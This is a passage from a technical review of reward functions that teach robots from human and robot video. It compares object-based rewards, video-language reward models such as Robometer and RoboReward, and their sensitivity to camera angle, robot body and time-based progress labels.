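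In simulation, an arm trained with GraphIRL's reward or a hand-written reward succeeded at reaching every time, compared with 48% for XIRL and 16% for a time-contrastive network. On Push, GraphIRL succeeded 83% of the time, the hand-written reward 51% and XIRL 19%. On Peg in Box, GraphIRL roughly matched the hand-written reward, and every image-based method failed. GraphIRL also needed few videos. In a shorter training run on Push, it reached 67% with 49 videos, a quarter of the full set, compared with 80% with all of them.

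The hand-written reward for Push is the squared distance between the cube and the target, which does not change until the arm touches the cube. That may be why a learned reward could beat it.

The trained policies then ran on a real xArm. The table adds GraphIRL's success rates to the earlier results for XIRL and the hand-written reward, as percentages of 15 trials per task.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
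|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 26 | 93 | 86 |
| Push | 27 | 47 | 60 |
| Peg in Box | 6 | 60 | 53 |

GraphIRL and the hand-written reward never differ by more than two successes, so we can't tell from these trials which is better. The gap to XIRL is much larger.

However, the real robot never computed a reward. It ran policies that had finished learning in simulation, where Kumar and colleagues took the boxes from the simulator's record of where everything was. They used the detector only on the human videos.

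GraphIRL did much worse when Protopapa and colleagues tried it on harder tasks. It succeeded 35% of the time at a two-dimensional sorting task, compared with 14% for XIRL, but only 4% and 0% of the time at two short three-dimensional tasks, and 0% at four longer ones. Bounding boxes may not be the main cause, because policies trained with Protopapa and colleagues' own object-based reward placed the first shoe in the shoe box in only 2.5% of attempts without the reward's bonus for finishing, compared with 99% with it.

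They also tested leaving out the robot's own box. This improved their method's success-to-failure ratio from 0.76 to 0.63 (lower is better) but worsened GraphIRL's from 0.79 to 0.88. So removing the robot doesn't always improve the reward, even when the task is entirely about objects.

### Rewarding the path of the object

GraphIRL compares the current scene with the scene when the task is finished. Other methods reward the robot for moving the object along the same path a person did.

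Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, did this in two dimensions for a four-fingered robot hand. Their method, HuDOR, finds the object in the first frame from a text prompt such as "green music box", then tracks a set of points on it. The reward at each step is the negative difference between how far the centre of the points has moved in the robot's video and in the human's. The robot starts by replaying the person's fingertip movements, and reinforcement learning corrects them.

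After at most an hour of practice, the robot hand picked up a piece of bread in 8 of 10 trials, slid and lifted a card in 7, and opened a music box in 6. A reward that compared whole images did about as well at sliding a sheet of paper, which fills much of the picture, but failed on the music box, where the camera is close and a human hand looks very different from a robot's. Matching the tracked points one by one also did worse than matching their average movement, because the same numbered point may be on the lid in one video and on the base in the other.

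Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, moved to three dimensions. Their system, Human2Sim2Robot, needs one video from a camera that also measures depth, plus phone scans of the object and the table. A pose estimator recovers the object's position and orientation in every frame, $T^{\text{goal}}_t$. A simulated robot then earns

$$r_t = \exp\Big(-\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{3} \lVert T^{\text{goal}}_t k_i - T^{\text{obj}}_t k_i \rVert\Big),$$

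where $T^{\text{obj}}_t$ is the object's current pose, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $k_1, k_2, k_3$ are three points fixed to the object, each a distance $L$ from its centre along one axis. These points put position and rotation on one scale. With $L$ at 10 cm, an object 5 cm off target has a total error of 15 cm. An object in the right place but turned by 30 degrees about one of its axes has an error of 10.4 cm, since two of the points are each 5.2 cm out. A larger $L$ makes rotation count for more.

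This reward does not include the person's hand, but Lum and colleagues begin each simulated attempt with the robot's fingers posed like the person's just before the object moved. When they added a reward for following the person's fingertips throughout, learning slowed and the final result was no better.

In one task, the robot has to put a plate in a rack, but the plate lies flat and is too big to grasp. The person in the video first tips it up against a wall. Lum and colleagues tried rewarding only closeness to the final pose, and also closeness to a straight line between the first and last poses. With either reward, the robot tried to move the plate directly towards the rack and got stuck. When rewarded for following the plate's full path in the video, it learned to tip the plate, but used different fingers from the person. The person lifted the plate with the little and ring fingers,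 while the larger robot hand used its ring finger and then clipped the plate between two others.

The policies transferred from simulation to a real arm and hand without further training. Across seven tasks with ten trials each, they beat by 55% a replay of the person's movements adjusted for the object's position. However, the reward follows a fixed timetable, as in the original time-contrastive networks.

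Lum and colleagues used one kind of robot hand, while *Dream2Flow* (2025) tested three robots: a Franka arm, a four-legged Spot and one arm of a humanoid GR1. It computes the reward from an object's three-dimensional motion, which it extracts from AI-generated video. Each robot succeeded from at least 94 of 100 door positions, about the same as with a reward that uses the simulator's exact object state. *X-Sim* (Dan, Kedia and Chao, 2025) also turns object motion into a reward, taking the motion from a human depth video and using the reward in a reconstructed simulation. It then adapts the policy to the real robot's camera images.

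### Rewarding the next movement

All of these need a video of the task in the robot's own scene or a simulated copy of it. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) instead uses everyday first-person video from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS.

For a task such as opening a microwave, they collect clips with a matching label, mark the relevant object in each frame, and track a grid of points. Head-mounted cameras move, so they subtract the average motion of the background. A network then learns to predict, from the current image, where each point will be in the next frame. When the robot makes an attempt, they track points on the object in its video and compare the observed movement of each point, $\Delta p_i$, with the predicted movement, $\Delta \hat p_i$:

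$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(\frac{\Delta \hat p_i \cdot \Delta p_i}{\lVert \Delta \hat p_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta p_i \rVert},\; 0\right).$$

The published formula omits the division by the number of points, $N$, but Verghese and Atkeson give the reward's range as 0 to 1. A point that moves in the predicted direction contributes 1, a point 60 degrees off contributes 0.5, and a point that moves backwards contributes 0. The lengths of the movements cancel, so opening a door slowly gives the same reward per step as opening it quickly.

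In early tests, finishing the task ended the attempt and stopped the reward, so the robot kept handling the object instead of finishing. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from the reward, which makes it negative at every step unless the movement matches the prediction perfectly.

Verghese and Atkeson designed their method in response to rewards such as VIP, which value a frame by the time left until the end of the video. Suppose someone opening a microwave stops for 20 frames to check a phone. A frame that would have been 10 steps from the end is now 30 steps away, so its value drops from −10 to −30 although the scene is the same. The pause lowers the value of every frame before it. If a network only predicts the next movement, a pause affects only the predictions made during it. Verghese and Atkeson also object that a value learned on human video has to carry over to robot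 video, and that nearly all the clips show successes, so an attempt that merely looks right can score well.

The experiments on a real Franka arm started with a policy trained to copy 10 demonstrations per task. That policy stayed fixed while reinforcement learning added small corrections over 100 attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half. This was repeated three times for each reward and task, and each result was tested 20 times. The figures are success rates in percent.

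| Task | 10 demonstrations only | Plus VIP reward | Plus motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45 | 23 | 77 |
| Fold a cloth | 45 | 8 | 73 |
| Wipe a counter | 40 | 22 | 57 |

Practicing with VIP's reward made the robot worse. In one attempt, the gripper missed the microwave's handle and pulled back anyway. VIP's reward stayed positive, while the motion reward was zero because the microwave hadn't moved. In one cloth-folding run with VIP, the robot learned to hold its gripper over the far corner without grasping the cloth, much as HOLD's arm had done with the puck.

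I would not judge VIP in general from the table, because VIP is one model for all tasks and works from a goal image, while Verghese and Atkeson train a new network for each task and specify which object matters.

In simulation, with 300,000 steps of practice instead of about 15,000, the two rewards worked equally well for learning to open a cabinet, but the motion reward still worked clearly better on the microwave task.

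The motion reward also depends on time, because one of the network's inputs is the fraction of the attempt that has passed. A slow robot may therefore get predictions for a stage it hasn't reached.

### What boxes, poses and tracks leave out

Each input format makes the reward blind to something.

| Method | Input to the reward | Discarded | Remaining dependence on the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphIRL | 2D boxes around objects and hand | Grip, force, deformation, most rotation | Boxes and distances change with the viewpoint |
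| HuDOR | Average 2D movement of points on the object | Hand position, grip, force, deformation, usually rotation | Human and robot videos need the same view |
| Human2Sim2Robot | 3D pose of one rigid object | Hand position, grip, force, deformation | Small if the camera is calibrated and the object visible |
| Verghese and Atkeson | Direction in which points on the object move | Hand position, grip, force, speed | Predictions must hold for the robot's viewpoint |

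None of these object-based rewards measures force. A gripper can crush a paper cup while carrying it along the right path, and a rigid pose can't represent the damage. Tracked points can follow a change of shape, which is why Verghese and Atkeson could fold cloth. An object's motion also gives some information about how the task was done, such as whether a full glass stayed upright. But Wang and colleagues point out that a robot can match the motion and still fail, and that a valid alternative way of doing the task can lose reward.

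Two-dimensional inputs leave out the scene's appearance but still depend on the camera's position. Two mugs 20 cm apart might be 120 pixels apart from a metre away and 60 pixels apart from two metres. From a camera in line with both, they overlap. GraphIRL's encoder can learn to align videos from different angles, but only for the kinds of angles in its training videos. Verghese and Atkeson's reward depends less on camera position because it compares predicted and observed movement within the same image. But an object moving straight towards the camera hardly shifts in the image, so its measured direction is mostly noise.

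### When the detector or tracker is wrong

How a tracking error affects learning depends on whether the robot trains in simulation or in the real world. Kumar, Lum, Protopapa and their respective colleagues all train in simulation, where object positions are exact. For Kumar and Lum, errors in tracking the human video still end up in the target, so the robot learns to follow a wrong target precisely. Guzey, Verghese and their respective colleagues train on real robots and track every attempt, so tracking errors go straight into the reward.

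Lum and colleagues traced most of their real-world failures to policies that exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, such as the friction of the table, and to large errors in the pose estimate when the hand hid the object. Pose estimation is also unreliable for shiny objects and for symmetric ones, since a plain cup looks the same however far it has turned. For symmetric objects, Lum and colleagues can keep only the points on the axis of symmetry, so that rotation about that axis doesn't affect the reward. They haven't extended the method to cloth or to objects with moving parts.

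*RoPT* (2026) reports that existing pose trackers output erratic poses when something fully covers the object, don't flag the problem, and don't recover when the object reappears. A reward computed from such poses would credit or penalise the robot for movements that never happened. Verghese and Atkeson pick a new set of points whenever more than 30% of those on the object disappear from view. They also found that tracking the whole scene instead of the relevant object made the reward noisier and learning slower.

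Protopapa and colleagues ran the most direct test of inaccurate boxes. They randomly shifted every box in each frame, typically by about a centimetre along each axis, and varied its size by about 5%. GraphIRL's ratio of successes to failures stayed at 0.79 after rounding, and their own method's fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When their method kept the robot's box, the same noise raised the ratio from 0.76 to 0.99, so the reward hardly differed between success and failure. The test did not include more serious errors, such as a detector missing an object or mistaking one for another.

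## Do rewards stay the same when the camera or the robot changes?

XIRL, R3M and VIP all helped robots learn, but a reward can help even if it changes with the camera or the body. Testing invariance directly means keeping the task fixed, changing the camera or the body, and measuring how much the reward changes.

### Measuring invariance

To test whether a reward changes with the camera, researchers can film one attempt from several positions at once. At any instant, all the cameras record the same task state, so an invariant reward function would give each of their images the same reward. The *cross-view spread* is the standard deviation of the rewards across cameras, averaged over time and over attempts. A function that returns the same number for every image has zero spread even if that number is wrong, so the test also needs the *mean absolute error*, the average gap between the predicted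 reward and the correct one.

Bodies are harder to compare because a hand and a gripper can never be in exactly the same state. Researchers usually record several robots in their own labs and check how accurately the reward scores each robot's attempts. Any difference in accuracy between robots may come from the task, the room or the camera as well as the body.

Two common metrics can fail to show that rewards change with the camera or robot. *Value-order correlation* is the correlation between the predicted reward of each frame in a successful video and the frame's position in time. If a reward function gives three moments 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from one camera and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 from another, both sets correlate perfectly with time, though the rewards are far apart. *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Dwibedi and colleagues computed it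 on frames, but it can also compare whole attempts at one task. Kendall's tau doesn't change if a new camera raises every score by the same amount.

A constant shift in the reward often doesn't harm learning, but it matters when a threshold decides whether the task is done. For example, the reward model Robometer has been used to end a robot's attempt and count it as a success whenever the predicted probability of success exceeded 0.6.

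The most practical measure of a reward is how often a robot trained on it succeeds. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress accurately, and that an accurate progress estimate can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

### Rewards from a video and a sentence

Video-language reward models, the successors to R3M and VIP, score a video against a written instruction instead of a goal image. Zhang and colleagues note that goal images are sensitive to changes in viewpoint and body. A written instruction doesn't depict a particular viewpoint or body, but it can leave out physical details that an image would show.

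Most of these models start from a general vision-language model that already recognises many objects from many angles. Developers then train it on recordings of many robots, all scored on the same scale. A half-finished task should get about the same score on any robot, so training encourages the model to ignore differences between robot bodies.

### How Robometer learns

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. ROBOMETER reads eight frames of a video and predicts progress at each one. Each prediction uses only the current and earlier frames, so a robot can use the estimates while it is still working.

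The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{pref}} + L_{\text{succ}}.$$

The progress loss, $L_{\text{prog}}$, is computed within one successful video. The target for frame $t$ of $T$ is the time label $t/T$. The model predicts probabilities for ten bins between 0 and 1. Frame 3 of 8 has a target of 0.375, which lies between the bin centres 0.35 and 0.45, so the target probabilities are 0.75 for the first bin and 0.25 for the second. The progress estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by probability.

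Time labels make no sense for a failed attempt, where progress can stop or reverse. The preference loss, $L_{\text{pref}}$, lets the model learn from failures anyway. The model receives two videos and one instruction, computes a score $z$, and estimates the probability that the first video follows the instruction better as $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ if the first video is better and $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$ if the second is. The pairs come from three sources:

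- two attempts at the same task with different results;
- videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them;
- a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards.

Half of the pairs with different tasks come from the same dataset, which stops the model from telling the videos apart by the look of the lab. The third part, $L_{\text{succ}}$, trains the model to recognise when the task is done. None of the three parts compares two views of the same moment or requires two bodies to get the same score.

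The training set, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. At most 7% of them show people. The largest source of human video, 37,030 clips from EPIC-Kitchens, contributes only to the preference loss because its descriptions and end times are unreliable. In early trials, training on EPIC-Kitchens alone helped the model predict rewards for robot video, but training on another human dataset, EgoDex, did not. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues suspect that EPIC-Kitchens helped because its kitchens are varied and cluttered.

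### Robots absent from the training data

They then tested Robometer on new recordings from three universities. The Koch, Trossen and SO-101 arms don't appear in Robometer's training data. The table also gives their results for *TOPReward* (2026), which needs no training. It asks an existing vision-language model whether the video shows the task being completed, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. The last two columns give Kendall's tau for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

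| Recordings | Arm in Robometer's training data | Robometer, correlation with time | Robometer, ranking | *TOPReward*, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka (USC) | Yes | 0.949 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Franka (MIT) | Yes | 0.945 | 0.572 | 0.286 |
| xArm | Yes | 0.980 | 0.750 | −0.111 |
| Koch, two arms | No | 0.967 | 0.477 | 0.183 |
| Trossen, two arms | No | 0.910 | 0.569 | −0.292 |
| SO-101 | No | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.533 |

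Robometer's average ranking score is 0.65 on the familiar arms and 0.64 on the new ones, so there is no sign that an unfamiliar arm lowers it. A score of 0.64 means about 82% of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties. But this is not a controlled comparison, because the SO-101 arm, which has the highest score, did only simple pick-and-place tasks. TOPReward's scores vary much more, and on two of the arms it tended to rank worse attempts above better ones.

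The preference loss seems to matter for new robots. Training with the progress loss alone gave an average ranking score of 0.29. Adding preferences raised it to 0.51, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64. On the Trossen robot, rewards from the progress loss alone barely followed successful videos, with a correlation of 0.20. Adding preferences raised the correlation to 0.90.

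Robometer also improved robots' behaviour. A Franka arm, in a set-up familiar from the training data, started with a policy that put a bowl on a table in 20% of attempts. About 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward raised this to 85%, compared with 55% for a rival reward model, RoboReward. The SO-101 arm provides better evidence on new robot bodies. It learned two tasks from a mix of expert and clumsy recordings, and its success rate with Robometer's reward was on average 2.4 times that with the best alternative reward.

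### RoboReward, and errors that the arm doesn't explain

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces the rival model and a benchmark for comparing such models. Its models watch a whole attempt and score the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

Existing robot datasets contain mostly successes, so researchers made failures from the successful videos. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and as a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The other keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

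The RoboRewardBench benchmark has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and a person checked every label. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, the newest from December 2025. Their own larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.665 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, had 0.906.

RoboReward 8B's error ranged widely, from 0.100 on one subset to 1.394 on another. The type of arm explains little of this spread, since both subsets use xArm robots and the error on subsets recorded with Franka arms ranged from 0.396 to 1.200. In the lowest-error subset, a single arm picks up objects and puts them down in front of an outside camera. In the highest-error subset, two arms unfold a towel, filmed from the robot's own viewpoint.

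The broad type of camera doesn't explain much of the variation in error either. RoboReward 8B's mean error is 0.69 on the five subsets filmed from the robot's viewpoint and 0.65 on the 17 filmed from outside. Tasks and scenes probably account for much of the remaining variation. The footage isn't always the obstacle, since GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.317 on the Franka subset where RoboReward 8B had 1.200.

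RoboRewardBench also doesn't test RoboReward itself on new robots, because every robot dataset in the benchmark supplied training examples too. Lee and colleagues did keep the test instructions out of training.

They checked whether these errors affect robot learning. In simulation, models with lower errors tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They then trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks, starting from a policy that succeeded in 5% of attempts on one task and 10% on the other.

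| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

### The same moment from many cameras

From some camera angles, a cube behind another looks like it is on top of it, or the robot's arm hides both. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these effects change Robometer's predictions.

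Five cameras filmed 30 simulated attempts to pick up a cube. The original Robometer's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 from the best camera. The correlation fell to 0.43 when predictions from the best and worst cameras were averaged, and to 0.50 when predictions from all five were averaged. The original model's reward therefore depends heavily on the camera, even in ManiSkill, a simulator that *ARS* (2026) lists as part of Robometer's training data.

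Tu and colleagues then adapted Robometer to four simulated tasks, training a separate version for each on attempts filmed from many angles. Some test cameras were well outside the range of the training angles, and some had a narrower field of view. The table gives the mean absolute error on a progress scale from 0 to 1. The first three columns of results use ordinary fine-tuning on the images. The last uses their own method, AnyviewMeter, which takes in images from both cameras together, with the second camera staying fixed.

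| Task | One camera, familiar angles | One camera, far angles | Two cameras averaged, far angles | AnyviewMeter, two cameras, far angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.074 | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack cubes | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.059 | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Moving a single camera to the far angles roughly doubled the error for pushing a cube and inserting a peg, but made little difference to the other two tasks. So a reward model that works from a new angle on one task may fail from that angle on another.

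### Telling the model where the camera is

AnyviewMeter's main addition is the camera's geometry. It divides each image into patches and computes the line of sight through the centre of each. If the camera is at position $c$ and the patch lies in direction $d$, the line is described by six numbers:

$$r = (d, m), \qquad m = c \times d.$$

The cross product $m$, called the *moment*, is the same for every point on the line, because $(c + s\,d) \times d = c \times d$ for any distance $s$. The six numbers therefore describe the line of sight itself, wherever on it the camera is. For two patches $i$ and $j$, perhaps from different cameras, the quantity

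$$d_i \cdot m_j + m_i \cdot d_j$$

is zero exactly when their lines meet or run parallel. Any other value means that the patches can't show the same point. The model receives these rays along with the image, and they also influence which patches it compares with one another.

With one camera, adding the rays lowered the error for picking up a cube in every camera group. When the field of view changed, the error fell from 0.117 to 0.092, or about 21%. This is the cleanest result, because Tu and colleagues used the other camera groups to choose which version of the model to keep. The rays cut the error by 27% at familiar angles and by about 14% at angles outside the training range, so they improve accuracy overall but don't help more at new angles.

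Predictions for the same moment also became more consistent. The cross-view spread fell from 0.041–0.057 to 0.034–0.048, depending on the camera group, but the reward still changes with the camera.

AnyviewMeter lets the model compare images taken by two cameras at the same instant before it makes a prediction. Averaging separate predictions would give a blocked camera's bad prediction half the weight. Across the four tasks, comparing the images first gave errors 41% to 69% lower than averaging the predictions of the fine-tuned single-camera model.

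Most of that gain comes from combining the images. For picking up a cube seen from the far angles, the two-camera model had an error of 0.037 without rays and 0.034 with them. Part of the gain also comes from the second camera staying fixed, which gives the model a familiar view however far the first camera moves.

On a real Franka arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, AnyviewMeter lowered the mean error over three tasks from 0.103 to 0.081. Tu and colleagues measured this error against time labels, on recordings that included no real failures. They ran each training comparison only once and have not yet trained a robot with the reward.

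### From human video to robot video

VIP's reward can also depend on the robot's own pose. Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, trained a model with VIP's loss and found that it gave a high value to an image in which the arm was in its goal position but had not picked up the cube. In simulation, a robot trained with this kind of reward learned only one of four tasks, even when the model kept training on the robot's new attempts.

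Their method, Goal-Contrastive Rewards (GCR), adds two terms to VIP's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{VIP}} - \omega_1\, S(g, g') + \omega_2\, S(g, g_{\text{neg}}).$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of two embeddings, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are weights. The images $g$ and $g'$ show the finished task in two different videos, possibly with different bodies, and the first new term pulls their embeddings together. The image $g_{\text{neg}}$ comes from the end of one of the robot's recent failures, and the second new term pushes its embedding away from the goal's. When the robot finds a way to earn high reward without finishing the task, the failed attempt becomes a training example for correcting the reward. With GCR, the simulated robot learned three of the four tasks in every run and the fourth in one run out of four.

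Biza and colleagues then added videos of other bodies. In simulation, 108 videos of a Kuka arm helped a Franka arm learn. 100 videos of three people opening a drawer helped a real four-legged Spot robot even more. In the simulated task where they removed the term that pulls goal images together, the Kuka videos no longer helped.

This is good evidence that human video can improve a robot's reward, but the reward was not tested on an unseen body. The training data included videos of the robot, which counted as much as those of the other body, and all goal images during practice came from the robot. In a plot of the drawer videos, the human and robot embeddings overlapped mostly in the middle of the task, when the drawer was sliding open, and less at the start and end.

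The newer benchmarks provide little evidence about human hands. ManiRewardBench, which accompanies TOPReward, has 130 tasks on Franka, SO-100/101 and YAM robots. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of robustness across embodiments. But the benchmark's published examples pair each task with one robot, such as building a pyramid with a two-armed YAM and packing a box with a Franka, so a difference in scores between robots could come from the tasks. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues mention human hands among the bodies in their new recordings but report no separate score for them.

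### Missing tests

*D&A* (2026), which varies the wording of instructions, is a good model for the missing tests. Its benchmark takes videos of 14 tasks on one two-armed robot and pairs each with ten versions of the same instruction, for 560 combinations. Because the video stays the same, any change in the score must come from the wording. A similar benchmark for embodiments would film a hand and several grippers moving the same objects through the same positions, in one room with one camera.

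There seems to be no published figure for how much the rewards from R3M and VIP vary between camera views. The closest evidence is that VIP's reward agreed with the simulator's hand-written reward from only some cameras. The 2017 camera-angle test of time-contrastive networks measured predicted joint positions, not a reward.

It is also unclear how much a given spread matters to a robot that learns by practice. A direct test would be to train the same robot several times, moving the reward camera each time, and compare the success rates. Biza and colleagues used a single reward camera, which stayed fixed in every experiment except the drawer task. AnyviewMeter requires each camera's exact position, and Tu and colleagues have not tested how errors in that position affect it on a real robot.

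Tests that change one thing at a time could also overstate how well rewards transfer. XIRL performed about as well as GraphIRL when only the body was new, but fell behind when the blocks looked new too. A robot in a new home would face a new camera position, new objects and perhaps a new gripper all at once.

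## Does distance to the goal measure progress?

A reward could ignore the camera and the body and still fail to measure progress. VIP trains the distance from a frame to the goal to match the number of steps left in the video, and Robometer learns to give frame $t$ of $T$ a progress of $t/T$. XIRL and time-contrastive networks don't use such labels, but they also learn from when frames occur in successful videos. If the person in the video goes straight to the goal, time and progress rise together, so this does little harm. But robots that learn by trial and error drop things, get stuck and start again, so their progress doesn't rise steadily with time.

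### A run with a dropped cup

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and its progress rises by 0.2 at each of five milestones: reaching the cup, grasping it, lifting it, holding it above the shelf and placing it there. In this invented run of ten frames, the robot drops the cup after lifting it and has to pick it up again.

| Frame | What happens | Time label | True progress | Where they disagree |
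|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm at rest | 0.1 | 0 | |
| 2 | Hand reaches the cup | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| 3 | Hand grasps the cup | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| 4 | Hand lifts the cup | 0.4 | 0.6 | Label 0.2 too low |
| 5 | Cup falls back on the table | 0.5 | 0.2 | **Label rises, progress falls** |
| 6 | Hand reaches the cup again | 0.6 | 0.2 | **Label rises, progress stalls** |
| 7 | Hand grasps the cup again | 0.7 | 0.4 | Label 0.3 too high |
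| 8 | Hand lifts the cup again | 0.8 | 0.6 | Label 0.2 too high |
| 9 | Cup is above the shelf | 0.9 | 0.8 | |
| 10 | Cup stands on the shelf | 1.0 | 1.0 | |

The time label rises by 0.1 at every step, including the one where the cup falls. VIP's version of the label, the number of steps left, decreases by one at every step, from 9 to 0. A progress-difference reward that matched it exactly would be the same for dropping the cup as for lifting it. Different milestone weights would change the true-progress column, but no sensible weights would make frame 5 better than frame 4.

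A trained network can do better than its labels. If frames 3 and 7 look identical, a network that scores one image at a time has to give them the same score. Trained on this run alone with a squared error, it would give both the average of their labels, 0.5. Its scores for frames 4, 5 and 6 would be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which correctly fall after the drop. A network that receives several frames at once can distinguish the first grasp from the second, so it can learn to reproduce the labels, including the mistake.

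### Time as a noisy measurement of progress

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, treat the time label as a measurement with an error. Let $p$ be the true progress of a physical state, between 0 and 1, which nobody can observe directly. If the same state turns up in several recordings, recording $e$ gives it the time label

$$g^{(e)} = p + \varepsilon_e,$$

where the error $\varepsilon_e$ depends on how fast that run went, where it paused and what went wrong.

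The error does damage in two ways. Within one recording of length $T_e$, the label's gain over the next $H$ frames is

$$g_{t+H} - g_t = \frac{H}{T_e},$$

which is the same everywhere. A policy that learns to prefer actions with large gains gets no help from it, because a slip gains as much as a clean fold. Across recordings, the same state gets different labels when operators work at different speeds. A network trained on those labels may then use irrelevant cues, such as the texture of the cloth, to account for the differences.

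UR-VC reduces the error by averaging labels across recordings. For each frame, it finds the most similar-looking frame in every other recording and replaces that frame's label with the mean of the matched frames' labels. It uses at most one frame from each recording because neighbouring frames in a recording share the same error. A match counts only if the two embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.90 and the two labels differ by at most 0.3.

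In the cup example, suppose the only other recording is a clean run of six frames with labels 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. Frames 2 to 4 of the clumsy run take the labels 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67 from it. If frame 5 matches the picture of a hand beside the cup, frames 5 to 8 become 0.33, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67. The corrected label falls at the drop, although nobody marked it. Because of the limit of 0.3, the method can't fully correct larger errors, such as when a robot undoes nearly all its work late in a run.

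The corrected label still measures time, specifically when a state usually occurs. Averaging cancels errors that differ between recordings, but if everyone pauses at the same difficult fold, the pause stays in the average.

Zhao and colleagues tested UR-VC on recordings of a two-armed robot that flattens and folds clothes. In 150 recordings, 13.4% of frames had a corrected label that fell noticeably over the next 1.7 seconds or so, whereas time labels never fall. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with time. The researchers then marked the 20% of frames with the largest corrected gains as good examples and trained a robot policy with those marks. This policy folded the garment in 142 of 180 trials, against 131 for a policy trained without the marks. Eight of the eleven additional successes came from one of the six table surfaces, and chance could easily produce a difference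 of this size. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because neither policy used uncorrected time labels.

### Scenes that come back

UR-VC assumes that scenes that look alike are equally far along in the task. In *Rethink Before You Execute*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that time labels can be used only if the scene at each moment of the task looks different from the scene at every other moment. They trained a small network on time labels to estimate a robot's progress, and used its estimates to decide when the robot should stop and replan its next movements.

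On tasks that met the condition, the labels were useful. Across 30 trials of an easy task, picking up drinks, the robot made 26.9% fewer calls to its planning model without succeeding less often. On the hardest task, packing hand cream, its success rate rose from 50.0% to 63.3%.

Ye and colleagues then deliberately broke the condition. They added a reversed copy to the end of each recording of the drinks task, so the robot appears to do the task and then undo it. Each scene therefore appears twice, with two labels that add up to 1. For example, a scene a fifth of the way through is labeled 0.2, and it reappears four fifths of the way through with the label 0.8. The best guess from the picture alone is then 0.5 for every frame. The trained network's estimates had no structure and did not correlate with the labels.

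The network also received the number of the current step. Ye and colleagues argue that if it had only counted steps, it would have fitted the mirrored recordings perfectly, so its estimates on ordinary tasks must come from its visual input. That is good evidence for this network, but large reward models could still rely on counting, since they have different inputs and far more capacity to learn a count.

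Many ordinary tasks also revisit a scene. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a hand that reaches for a drawer, puts something in it and withdraws past the point where it came in. The hand is at that point twice, first with four steps to go and then with one. A network that receives single images predicts the average, 2.5, both times. The prediction rises from 2.5 to 3 just after the first visit and from 2 to 2.5 as the hand withdraws, so both moves look like setbacks.

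The averaging that helped with the dropped cup does harm here. The second grasp of the cup was no further along than the first, but the withdrawing hand has finished most of the task. The network can't tell the two cases apart from a single picture, so Liu and colleagues suggest also giving it earlier frames. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short window of frames may not be enough when a robot has to move several objects one after another, because each pick looks the same and the network has to remember how many came before.

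A network that receives a history of frames can also learn to count them, so some developers make counting harder. Liang and colleagues describe how RynnValue trains on randomly sampled and shuffled frames, and how another model, ReWiND, marks the position of only the first frame.

### Why a clock gets a perfect score

The usual test of a progress model is the value-order correlation (VOC) from the last section, which compares a model's scores with the order of the frames. It runs from −1 to 1, and scores that rise steadily with time get a 1. Some researchers correlate the scores themselves, and others only their ranks.

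The test is popular because it needs no labels, but it scores models against elapsed time rather than true progress. In the cup example, a model that output true progress exactly would have a VOC of only 0.81, because its score would fall at the drop, while a model that output $t/T$ regardless of the video would have a VOC of 1.

The test is still somewhat useful on clean demonstrations, because a model will fail it if its scores jump about at random or if it can't recognise the later stages of a task. But a model that tracks elapsed time can do as well as one that tracks the cup, because both give the same scores on those videos.

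### VIP on runs that fail

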